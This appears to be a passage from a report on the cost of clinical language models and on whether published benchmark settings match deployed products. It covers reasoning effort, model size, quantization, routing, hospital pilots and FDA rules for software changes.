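Reducing reasoning effort is the easiest way to cut costs, since it usually means changing one setting. On the eight general, non-medical tests in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), GPT-5 used 23 times as many tokens at high effort (82 million) as at minimal (3.5 million). Its score was 68 at high effort, 67 at medium and 64 at low, but fell to 44 at minimal. A hospital that finds little loss at low effort and then switches to minimal to save more could lose most of the benefit of reasoning.

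Researchers tested GPT-5 on 260 multiple-choice ophthalmology questions from a specialist course, running its three sizes (full, mini and nano) at four effort levels each, for 12 configurations. The questions are not freely available, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. The full model at high effort did best, with 96.5% right. OpenAI's older o3 got two fewer questions right, scoring 95.8%.

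Several GPT-5 configurations lay on the cost-accuracy frontier, meaning that no other tested configuration was at least as accurate for less money. The researchers judged GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort to offer the best balance of cost and accuracy. GPT-5 nano was significantly less accurate than the full model's best result at every level of reasoning effort.

These results support using a cheap setting for similar questions, but they are less informative about patients with difficult cases. With 260 questions, the 95% interval around the top score runs from 94.2% to 98.5%, which is too wide to separate configurations a percentage point or two apart. A score near the maximum also leaves little room for a better configuration to score higher.

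The savings can also be large on a hospital's own hardware. At $2 per processor hour, running gpt-oss 120b on the checkable *Medmarks* tasks would cost $78 at high effort and $11 at medium, with nearly the same win rate. On that evidence, a hospital would need a strong reason to choose high effort for all its work.

### Smaller models

Larger models usually do better, but how much better depends on the task. In *Medmarks*, average win rates rose from 0.373 for the smallest group of downloadable models to 0.546 for the largest. On an easy test of medical codes and concepts, the largest models averaged 94.5% and the smallest 41.4%. On the expert-level questions in MedXpertQA, the averages were about 29% and 15%. The gap was fewer points there because even the large models got most of the questions wrong.

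Smaller models also tended to be more sensitive to the order of the answer options. A clinical prompt also lists medications, problems and possible diagnoses in some order, although it has no lettered options. An average exam score would not show whether that order affects the model's answer.

A small model can match a larger one when given the right document. With the relevant abstract, the general Gemma 4B scored 76.0% on PubMedQA using a short reasoning budget, compared with 74.7% for MedGemma 27B answering directly. The difference is within the margin of error, and the listed price per token is five times lower for a 4B model. Without supporting text, the small model scored far lower than the large one on MIRAGE, so replacing the large model is risky if the search often returns the wrong document.

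In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six downloadable models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on real French-language records at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. They ran the models on the hospital's own server because data-protection rules kept them from sending patient data to an outside service.

The simplest task was to find two invented sentences, one naming a dinosaur and the other giving its color, in a discharge letter of 1,000 to 3,000 words. The best model had an F1 score of 99.8%, which combines the share of its findings that are right with the share of true items it finds. The task is easier than most clinical searches because sentences about a dinosaur stand out in a discharge letter.

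Results on clinical tasks were much worse. The best F1 scores, averaged across categories, were 0.35 out of 1 for finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 letters and 0.34 for finding names, dates and other identifying details. Clinicians found invented content in 55% of one model's translations. They generally rated the models' patient-friendly letters and decision support between dissatisfied and neutral.

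Xu and colleagues conclude that small models are currently inadequate for these harder tasks. They didn't test a larger model on the same documents, so their results do not show how much better one would have done. They also gave the models no worked examples or retrieved text. Language may be a further difficulty. *Small Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Information Extraction in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested models on 1,221 transcripts of Persian palliative-care calls and found that performance depended strongly on both model size and whether the models read Persian or a translation. A hospital that works in a less widely used language may lose more by choosing a small model than English exam scores suggest.

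### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization lets a hospital run a larger model on cheaper hardware. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that the weights of a 27B model take up about 17 gigabytes at 4 bits, compared with 54 at 16 bits. The 4-bit version fits on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, where it could in theory generate 57 tokens per second, faster than the 16-bit version on an A100.

The server's memory has to hold the model's weights and intermediate results for every token in the prompt and the answer, so long records and long reasoning need more memory. A quantized model that works on exam questions may run out of memory on a patient with a long record.

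Warner and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy with two versions of one model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, with and without reasoning training. They saw little or no loss on most medical benchmarks at 8 bits, and a small loss on most of them at 4 bits. They also cite earlier work in which losses grew below 4 bits and in smaller models. Given these results, 8 bits is a low-risk choice for similar models, but a hospital should test a 4-bit version on its own tasks. Models trained to run at 4 bits, such as Kimi K2.6 at Hokkaido, may lose less.

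The available hardware often determines the precision at which a model runs. *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* describes running Meditron-7B, a medical model, at 4 bits for this reason. In Lausanne, the older graphics processors could not handle the 16-bit format in which developers had released some of the models, so the software expanded the weights to 32 bits. This doubled their size, and part of them had to be held in the server's slower main memory. A 24B model, for example, needs 96 gigabytes at 32 bits, and the three processors had only 72 in total.

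### Shorter prompts and conventional models

Cutting a prompt saves input tokens but may remove the text that made the model useful. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, using stored records from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. They tried to predict which patients sent home from the emergency department would return and need admission within nine days, which happened after just over 1% of visits.

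A language model first summarized how ill the patient was, using the notes and coded data such as diagnoses and medications. In a second request, the model estimated the risk from the summary and coded data. Some versions of the prompt included one, two or three example patients for each outcome. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained conventional models, including logistic regression and CatBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), on the coded data alone.

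The table gives accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned and needed admission gets a higher risk estimate than one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Hospital | Model | AUC | Tokens per visit | Seconds per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weill Cornell | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no examples | 0.703 | 10,511 | 1.22 |
| Weill Cornell | Gemini 2.5 Flash, three examples per outcome | 0.746 | 17,632 | 1.44 |
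| Weill Cornell | Qwen3-8B, three examples per outcome | 0.713 | 14,370 | 3.68 |
| Weill Cornell | CatBoost | 0.723 | None | About 0.001 |
| Vanderbilt | GPT-5 mini, no examples | 0.789 | 7,599 | 1.39 |
| Vanderbilt | Logistic regression | 0.799 | None | About 0.001 |

At Weill Cornell, dropping the examples would cut token use by 40%, but Gemini would no longer beat CatBoost. The hospital would be paying for a language model that did worse than a nearly free alternative. At Vanderbilt, extra examples did not consistently help, so dropping them might not hurt performance there.

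Gemini's advantage over CatBoost was small even with the examples, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.045. On a shared test set with 231 returning patients who needed admission, Gemini identified 164 and CatBoost 172 at the chosen cut-offs, although they may have raised different numbers of false alarms. The Vanderbilt sample had only 106 such patients in total. The interval there runs from GPT-5 mini being 0.18 worse than logistic regression to 0.07 better, which is too wide to call the methods equal.

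The paper projects that a department with 100,000 visits a year would use 5,634 million tokens at Weill Cornell's rate. That figure is the total for four experiments, with zero, one, two and three examples, but a hospital would run only one of them. With three examples, the department would use 1,763 million tokens, costing at least $17,600 at GPT-6 Astra's prices and much less with a small model. Qwen3-8B was cheap to run, processing the same number of visits in 92 hours on one gaming card, but its AUC was below CatBoost's.

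### Shorter records and grouped tasks

Hospitals can shorten a record by searching it for relevant passages or by summarizing it. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula give a range of 500 to 3,000 tokens for retrieved text. In the earlier GPT-6 Astra example, sending 3,000 tokens instead of a 50,000-token record would save 47 cents per request, or about $343,000 a year. But the model can't use anything the search misses, such as an old allergy, and may have no way to tell that it is missing.

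Liu and colleagues found that summarizing notes had opposite effects at two hospitals. They converted either the original notes or summaries of them into numbers, which CatBoost used alongside the coded data. Replacing the notes with Gemini's summaries raised AUC from 0.666 to 0.720 at Weill Cornell, while replacing them with GPT-5 mini's summaries lowered it from 0.765 to 0.677 at Vanderbilt. A language model reading the same summaries might behave differently from CatBoost.

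Summaries can also add errors. About 24% of Gemini's summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the records did not support, usually a medical condition. A model has to read the whole record to summarize it, so the hospital saves money only if it uses the summary several times. An unsupported diagnosis could then affect every later request that uses the summary.

Grouping tasks also avoids paying for the same text repeatedly. In the Astra example with short reasoning, ten separate questions about a 5,000-token record cost 90 cents. Asking them all in one request costs 45 cents, because the model reads the record once but still writes ten answers. The saving is larger when the answers are short.

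In the best-known test of grouping, *A strategy for cost-effective large language model use at health system-scale*, Klang and colleagues (2024) ran more than 300,000 experiments on ten models with real patient data. Performance fell as they put more notes and questions into each request, but the two strongest models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, could handle up to 50 tasks at once, which cut costs by as much as 17-fold. These results are now mainly of historical interest because newer models accept much longer prompts and may handle more than 50 tasks.

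Discounts for repeated text now offer part of the same saving without grouping tasks into one request, where a single failure can affect many of them. If a reply to 50 questions reaches its token cap after the 38th answer, the last 12 are missing. When the tasks concern different patients, the model could also attach one patient's result to another.

### Routing

Routing saves money by sending only some requests to an expensive configuration. In the Astra example, if software assigns short reasoning to 80% of the short-record requests and long reasoning to the other 20%, the average cost is 14.5 cents per request, and the annual bill is about $106,000 instead of $266,000. Whether accuracy suffers depends on how well the software identifies the cases that need more reasoning.

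Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's figures suggest that agreement among five cheap answers is only a weak sign that the majority answer is right. The five samples contained at most two different answers 64% of the time when the majority was right and about 25% of the time when it was wrong. If the majority were right on 60% of questions and the software accepted its answer whenever there were at most two different answers, it would accept an answer on 48% of questions, and about one in five of those answers would be wrong.

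Requiring all five answers to match would be safer, since they matched in only 0.7% of cases where the majority answer was wrong. But they also matched in only 15.3% of cases where it was right, so the software would send more than 90% of questions to the expensive configuration, on top of the cost of the five cheap answers. These figures combine results from several fairly weak models, and a stronger model's answers might match more often when they are right.

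### The case for cheap configurations

Cheaper models are improving, and some tasks don't need a large one. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) reports that the best configuration of a 1.7B model averaged 9.2 points higher than a 32B model on Italian medical text tasks. Further training on the tasks was the most effective method. In Lausanne, a much smaller and older kind of language model, trained to find identifying details, scored 0.94 on that task, compared with 0.34 for the best general model. For a narrow, repetitive job, a hospital with suitable training data may get better results for less money from a smaller model.

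Price is also an unreliable guide to quality among large models. In *Medmarks*, Grok 4 cost about ten times as much per question as the cheaper proprietary models, yet GPT-5.1, the cheapest of them, scored slightly higher. Newer models can also be cheaper. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

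Lower token prices don't always mean lower bills, because newer models may use more tokens. On Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-5 at high effort used 82 million tokens and o3 used 50 million. That increase would have almost entirely cancelled out a 40% cut in the token price. The compute gap may also persist as models improve. If the tested and deployed configurations both gain ten points, patients are better off, but the published score still overstates what the hospital's system can do by the same amount.

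A cheap system may also do more good because it can reach more patients. With $65,700, the hospital in the first example could check all 730,000 short-record notes with short reasoning, or 180,000 with long reasoning. If short reasoning finds 40 serious errors per 10,000 notes and long reasoning finds 50, the hospital would find 2,920 serious errors a year with short reasoning and 900 with long reasoning. If the hospital chooses which notes to check at random, long reasoning has to find about four times as many errors per note to be the better use of the money.

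That changes if the hospital can tell which notes are risky. If the riskiest quarter contained 80% of the errors, using long reasoning on those notes alone would also find about 2,920 errors. A conventional risk model could select the notes at almost no cost.

Wider use also produces more mistakes. If 2% of checks raise a false alarm, checking every note produces 14,600 false alarms a year, which take about 490 hours of staff time at two minutes each. That time could cost as much as the tokens. For a clinic that cannot afford the expensive configuration, though, the relevant comparison is between the cheap system and no system, and a published score from a more expensive configuration doesn't provide it. The randomized trial in Kenyan primary care made that kind of comparison by testing care with and without a language model.

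## Whether tested settings match the products clinicians use

To judge whether a published score applies to the product it would buy, a hospital needs to know which settings the researchers used, which ones the product uses, and whether the supplier has changed them since. Evidence on whether the settings match comes from reporting guidelines, suppliers' own tests, a disputed comparison of products and a few hospital deployments. Only the deployments involve live care, and they measured adoption or compared care with and without a model, but did not measure the effect of different settings.

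### Settings in published studies

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a 2025 review by Huo and colleagues in JAMA Network Open, examined 137 studies of medical chatbots. Of these, 136 did not give enough information to identify the exact model version tested. None adequately described settings such as temperature and token length, and only 54 gave the date when they queried the chatbot. The review's search ended in October 2023, before suppliers sold reasoning models, so it doesn't show how often newer studies report reasoning effort.

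Test dates matter most for studies that use a public chat website, because the website shows no token cap and often no exact version. With a date, a reader can at least look up which model the supplier offered at the time.

Two reporting guidelines from 2025 recommend more disclosure. TRIPOD-LLM, which covers medical studies of language models in general, recommends reporting the model's name and version and the settings used to generate text. Its examples of settings include temperature, random seed and maximum token length, so a study that follows it should disclose a token cap. Reasoning effort is not among the examples, and researchers could easily leave it out. CHART, which covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, recommends reporting the version, how the researchers reached the model and when they queried it.

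Reasoning effort can affect scores a good deal, as GPT-5.4's 6.4-point loss with reasoning off showed, and some studies report which setting they used. *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatry tasks, labels one entry "GPT 5 Medium", so a hospital that runs GPT-5 at low effort can see that the score comes from a different setting.

### One product name for several models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's system card, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

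OpenAI tested the two main models separately on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations chosen because leading models found them difficult. The reasoning model scored 46.2% and the fast one 25.5%. On difficult health conversations, OpenAI also reported factual error rates of 1.6% for the reasoning model and 3.6% for the fast one. Because these are two different models, not one model at two settings, the differences can't be attributed to reasoning alone. But for a user who sees only "GPT-5", the quality of the answer still depends on which model responds.

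The score that a user should expect depends on the router:

expected score = r × 46.2 + (1 − r) × 25.5

Here r is the share of health questions that go to the reasoning model. The expected score is 27.6% if r is 10% and 35.9% if r is 50%. The formula assumes that the router picks questions at random. A router that sent the reasoning model the questions on which it helps most would score higher.

Days after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These figures cover all kinds of questions, and the share for medical questions may have been higher. Still, on a typical day, most free users did not use the model behind the headline score of 46.2%.

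In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had stopped automatically choosing between its fast and reasoning models for users on its free and cheapest paid plans. Those users now got the fast model unless they selected the reasoning one. A doctor with a free account who asked the same hard question in November and January could therefore have received answers from different kinds of model without changing any settings.

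The products that suppliers sold to clinicians in 2026 differ from their base models in more than reasoning effort. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026), a page that compiles benchmark scores, lists ChatGPT for Clinicians at 59, the base version of GPT-5.4 at 48.1 and the original GPT-5 at 46.2. The clinicians' product leads GPT-5.4 by more than five times as much as GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5. Such a product can differ in its instructions, sources and tools as well as in how much it reasons, so the 11-point difference does not measure the effect of compute. The figures are also second-hand, and OpenAI produced the originals for its own product. Because the product scored higher than its base model here, a hospital that relied on the base model's score would underestimate the product.

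Testing the product itself avoids part of this problem. OpenAI had physicians rate ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version that hospitals can connect to Epic's electronic record. MarketScale's *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare is getting wired into Epic* repeats OpenAI's finding that, across 27 clinical uses involving connected records, physicians rated responses safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings and unsafe in about 39. The article recommends treating the figures as a starting point for a hospital's own acceptance criteria, which seems right. The 99.1% applies to a hospital only if its staff get the same model, effort and token cap as the raters did, and if its records resemble those in the test.

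### Defaults that change under the same name

Suppliers also change how much a product reasons without changing its name. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had lowered the default effort of Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium in March because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Users complained that the tool had become less capable. Anthropic restored the higher default in April, after users said they would rather start with high effort and lower it themselves for simple tasks.

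The same account also describes a bug that discarded earlier reasoning from some conversations and a new instruction for the model to keep its replies short. Each change affected different users at different times, which made the cause hard to identify. Programmers can often tell that a tool has become worse, because their code stops working. A clinician who gets a plausible but less careful list of diagnoses may have no such sign, and cannot see how much reasoning went into it.

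Providers can also send requests to the wrong servers. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a routing error had sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after an unrelated change to load balancing. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. A hospital that tested the model with a few hundred questions in a week when few requests were misrouted would not have detected it either.

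Neither case was medical, but both affected general-purpose models that a clinical product could be built on. A change in the middle of a study would produce a score that fits no configuration. Suppose that researchers collect 400 answers before a default changes and 200 after it, with accuracies of 85% and 79%. They would report 83%, which describes neither the old setting nor the new one. Researchers can prevent this by setting the effort explicitly in every request. They cannot do so with a product that offers no such control. (Whether regulators would treat such a change as a modification of a medical device is a separate matter.)

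### General models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate

Two products made for clinicians give researchers very little control. OpenEvidence answers medical questions from published literature and is free, with advertisements, for verified US clinicians. UpToDate Expert AI is an addition to UpToDate, a subscription reference work. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared both products with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench.

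Nature Medicine published a much revised version in June 2026. According to its *Peer Review File* (2026), the revision changed the general models to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and added a test built from 100 questions that clinicians had asked a GPT system during their work at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. Twelve physicians scored the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three rating each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

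| System | How the researchers reached it | Mean score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | API | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | API | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | API | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | Browser | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | Browser | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Browser | 3.17 | 19% |

All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Their agreement on individual answers was low, but most disagreements were by one point, and each system's average came from 300 ratings. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful or invented content.

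A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because Vishwanath and colleagues sent questions to the general models through an API, a direct connection for software, but typed them into web pages for the clinical tools. A web page can add hidden instructions, time limits and limits on answer length. The researchers agreed that these factors can materially affect the answers, but replied that the clinical tools were available only through web pages, both to them and to ordinary users. They also argued that hospitals often use the general models through an API.

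The score of 3.54 is more informative for a hospital that builds its own assistant on GPT-5.2 through an API than for a doctor who uses the ChatGPT website, because the site may choose a different model or reasoning effort. For OpenEvidence and UpToDate, the study tested the configuration that clinicians used at the time, which is a strength.

It is unclear whether the general models won because they reasoned for longer. The researchers told reviewers that they used a temperature of 0, a fixed random seed and search tools, but they did not give the reasoning effort or answer a reviewer's request for token limits. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none", which is the default. Anthropic's documentation says that users cannot change Claude's temperature while extended thinking is on. If the models received the temperature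 setting as described, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 probably answered without separate reasoning. They may not have received it, because some connecting software quietly drops settings that a model does not accept.

If it is correct, long hidden reasoning cannot explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude beat the clinical tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning users cannot turn off, had the highest average, but the differences among the three general models were not significant. The study may understate what GPT-5.2 and Claude could do at high effort.

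Compute could still matter through model size. OpenEvidence and UpToDate do not disclose the size of their models, but small models would help them answer many clinicians quickly. Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, has to be fast and cheap enough for an enormous number of searches, and it scored about the same as the clinical tools. This is only weak evidence that model size explains the scores, because Google's feature also differs from the general models in its instructions and answer length.

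Other differences in the results have little to do with compute. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84. In their notes on low-scoring answers, physicians described 13 of OpenEvidence's as disorganized or hard to follow, compared with 5 from the other five systems combined. They also noted that 12 of its answers omitted something important for safety. More reasoning might prevent some omissions, but a better layout would probably do more for clarity.

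UpToDate's low average may come mostly from its refusals. If physicians gave a refusal the lowest score, 1, then the questions that UpToDate did answer averaged

(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 = 3.68

The same correction puts Gemini between 3.65 and 3.70. On this assumption, UpToDate was as good as the best general model when it answered. If the averages already leave out refusals, this calculation does not apply and UpToDate's answers were worse.

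The choice of questions may also have favoured the general models, because all 100 came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT system. In an interview for *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher, said he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If others do the same, questions sent to a GPT system will include more of the cases that suit it.

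OpenEvidence called for a retraction. According to Spichak, the company alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing tool, and it had declined. The lead researcher, Eric Oermann, said the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests according to the rules. A later preprint found the opposite, with OpenEvidence ahead. None of its authors work for the company, but OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Neither study is conclusive, and a hospital would do better to test both kinds of product on its own clinicians' questions.

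*Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found the opposite ranking, with OpenEvidence giving relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of questions, compared with 2% to 10% for general models. ChatRWD, a system that runs new analyses of patient data, did so for 58%. The paper suggested that general models would do better if they could retrieve recent literature. Two years later, general models could search and were also much stronger, so these two studies can't show how much each change contributed to the reversal.

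In the 2026 comparison, the researchers did not measure response times, as they acknowledged after a reviewer raised the issue, and their price table excludes reasoning tokens. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the study whether the best-scoring configuration would meet a 10-second limit or what it would cost per question.

### Assistants in daily use

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs an assistant inside Epic on its own server. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel) describes its configuration in more detail than most studies do. The model is Qwen3-235B, stored at 8 bits per weight. A smaller Qwen3 model lost little or no accuracy at that precision on most medical benchmarks. For each question, the software adds up to 20 hospital documents to the prompt, stopping at 50,000 characters,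 and can add the 10 most recent suitable documents from a regional network.

The hospital runs two configurations under one name, and clinicians can switch between the standard mode and a faster one without reasoning. Before it updates the model, the team tests it on MedQA and on tasks of its own. A group of physicians then tries it in real clinical work for a set period, and their feedback decides whether everyone gets it. This last step tests the deployed configuration, which few hospitals are known to do. But Griot and colleagues do not report results for the two modes separately, so clinicians have no estimate of how much less accurate the faster mode is.

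They also report the server's capacity but not how long users waited. It can work on up to 50 requests at once and finishes about two per second. If both figures describe the same conditions, the average wait at full load follows from a basic rule of queueing:

average time per request = requests in progress ÷ requests finished per second = 50 ÷ 2 = 25 seconds

Normal use was far below full load. Between May and October 2025, the hospital logged about 130 messages a day, which the server could in theory process in just over a minute. Most answers should therefore have arrived faster than they would at full load, but one physician in the pilot complained of getting no response after 3 minutes. With so little traffic, a technical fault is a more likely cause than a full server, and the pilot had some technical faults in its first week.

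Of the 28 physicians in the pilot, 18 used the assistant daily and 5 gave up after trying it. After the hospital opened it to all staff, 1,028 people started 14,910 conversations in five months. A Stanford profile, *Maxime Griot*, now reports more than 2,000 users. These figures show that staff found the assistant worth using, but the researchers deliberately did not measure patient outcomes or time saved, so the study cannot show whether the answers were good enough.

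The benefit of extra reasoning should depend on what staff used the assistant for. In routine use, staff looked for specific information in 37% of conversations, asked for summaries in 27%, and asked for help with clinical decisions in 11%. Extra reasoning may add little when the answer is in the supplied text, as happened with abstracts in the PubMedQA experiments. Working out a risk score is closer to the calculation tasks on which longer reasoning helped in the Yonsei experiments. When geriatricians asked the assistant to work out a bleeding-risk score, it found the right data but misinterpreted some of the score's components.

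User feedback is unlikely to reveal a small loss from a lower setting. Staff rated fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies in routine use, and 100 of the 190 ratings were negative. If a change in settings made bad answers 10% more common and negative ratings rose proportionally, the hospital would receive about 110 negative ratings over five months instead of 100. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

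Comparing the two modes using the hospital's logs would be misleading because clinicians probably choose the fast mode for simple questions. The fast mode could therefore have a better record than the reasoning mode even if it is less accurate on every type of question.

Nadalini (2026), a Dutch study with a similar limitation, describes a nine-week pilot at a university hospital in which 21 residents and 4 physician assistants used a language model inside the record system to draft 379 discharge summaries. Staff copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, but identifiable text from the model remained in only 29.1% of the final letters. Heavy editing can hide the effect of a cheaper configuration, because staff would spend more time correcting a worse draft before anyone else saw it.

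The best-known results from live use come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and Penda, covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes in the background and warned them of possible errors. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

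GPT-4o answers without a separate reasoning stage, and clinicians do not have to wait for a check that runs in the background. The results come from a fast configuration in actual use, so there was no compute gap between the study and the clinics at the time. There would be a gap if another health service cited the 16% figure to support a smaller model, or if Penda moved to a reasoning model whose warnings arrived after the patient had left.

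The tool's success also depended on more than its settings. Korom and colleagues stress "active deployment", in which Penda coached its clinicians, tracked how they responded to warnings and encouraged them to act on the warnings. Another clinic could use the same model, prompt and token cap and still see less benefit. The later randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues also tested only one configuration.

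### Separating compute from everything else

*Mind the Performance Gap*, a 2021 study by Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan, has already separated the causes of a performance gap for an older kind of medical software, a conventional model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of acquiring an infection during the stay. The researchers had validated the model on stored records from 2019–20, then ran it live for a year from July 2020, on 26,864 hospital stays.

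The model did slightly worse in live use. It ranked patients by risk almost as well as before, with its AUC falling from 0.778 to 0.767, well within the margin of error. But its predicted risks became less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, rose from 0.163 to 0.189.

The obvious suspect was the pandemic, which had changed both the patients and their care. To check, Otles and colleagues scored the same live year a second time, using data extracted afterwards from the research database that had supplied the original test. This gave them two comparisons:

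total gap = (old year, research data − live year, research data) + (live year, research data − live year, live data)

The first bracket measures the effect of time, because only the year changes. The second measures the effect of infrastructure, because the patients are the same and only the source of the data changes. Most of the gap came from infrastructure. The live system received its data at different times and in a different form from the research database.

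Language models in hospitals have the same weakness. In Brussels, one of the assistant's reported omissions occurred because the hospital's data connection had not indexed pathology results correctly. A test on complete written cases would not have revealed this fault, and more reasoning could not have fixed it. A hospital that saw a lower score in live use but not its cause might blame the faster mode and pay for more compute that would not help.

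The Michigan method would also work for compute. A hospital could store the exact prompts its system received, rerun them at the published study's settings and compare the two sets of answers. Any difference beyond normal variation between runs would come from the settings. None of the Belgian, Dutch or Kenyan studies did this. They also didn't vary reasoning effort, token cap or model size in live care while holding everything else fixed, and no other published live study appears to have done so. It is therefore unknown whether a clinic's patients would fare differently at high effort than at low, even for products that thousands of clinicians already use.

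## What regulators count as a change to the software

A supplier may need a regulator's permission before lowering the reasoning effort of an authorized medical device. In the United States, this depends on how much the change could affect safety or effectiveness, whether or not the model's weights change. The rules for updating medical AI grew out of a concern about software that learns, so applying them to a token cap takes some interpretation. The examples in the US guidance on updates are hypothetical, and none involves limiting how much a model reasons. The evidence consists of laws, guidance documents, official presentations and lawyers' commentary.

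### Locked and adaptive software

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use, while an adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour as it learns from new data. Most medical AI at the time used conventional models, such as image classifiers, in which fixed weights normally meant that the same input produced the same output. A device that kept learning after its review posed a new problem, because the version in use could come to differ from the one the FDA had examined.

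FDA still often describes changes in terms of learning. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a set of FDA slides, describes one part of a change plan as what the manufacturer intends the algorithm "to become as it learns". FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) treats locking as a matter of degree, from devices updated once a year or less often, which are "primarily 'locked'", to devices that adapt continuously to new data.

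A language model can meet only half of the 2019 definition. Its weights stay fixed in use, but its answers to the same patient record can vary from run to run and can change with the token cap, routing and other parts of the configuration. Quantization is a borderline case because it alters the stored weights without any learning.

Even a change of processor can alter a language model's output. Computers round the result of each addition, and different processors may add the same numbers in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The differences inside a language model are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks, and that choice affects all the text that follows.

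### When a change needs a new submission

Most devices that need FDA review reach the US market through a 510(k), an application showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. FDA calls applications of all three types "marketing submissions."

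The supplier of a device with a 510(k) must file a new one before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The regulation gives a significant change in design as an example. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement. Both tests apply whether or not the software has learned anything.

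Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a supplier should ask whether a change creates a new risk of significant harm, and whether it could significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications tied to the device's intended use. A lower reasoning budget could do either if it makes the software miss more cases.

Suppliers don't have to ask FDA about smaller changes in advance, but they must document them under their quality system, the procedures that the law requires for designing, making and modifying devices. Suppliers of devices with premarket approval also list such changes in periodic reports to FDA.

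### Predetermined change control plans

A 2022 law lets suppliers get some significant changes authorized in advance. The supplier submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if FDA authorizes both, the supplier can later make the listed changes without a new submission. The law covers all kinds of device. The plans are optional, according to FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

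Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices to December 2024 and the current version to August 18, 2025. FDA's summary of the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain the same three parts as before: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 text explains each part in detail. That text is mostly advice, and suppliers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

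The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the supplier expects after it. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the supplier can test. The description should also state how often updates are expected, whether software or people will make each change, and whether the change will apply everywhere or only at certain sites. The changes should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness and must keep the device within its intended use.

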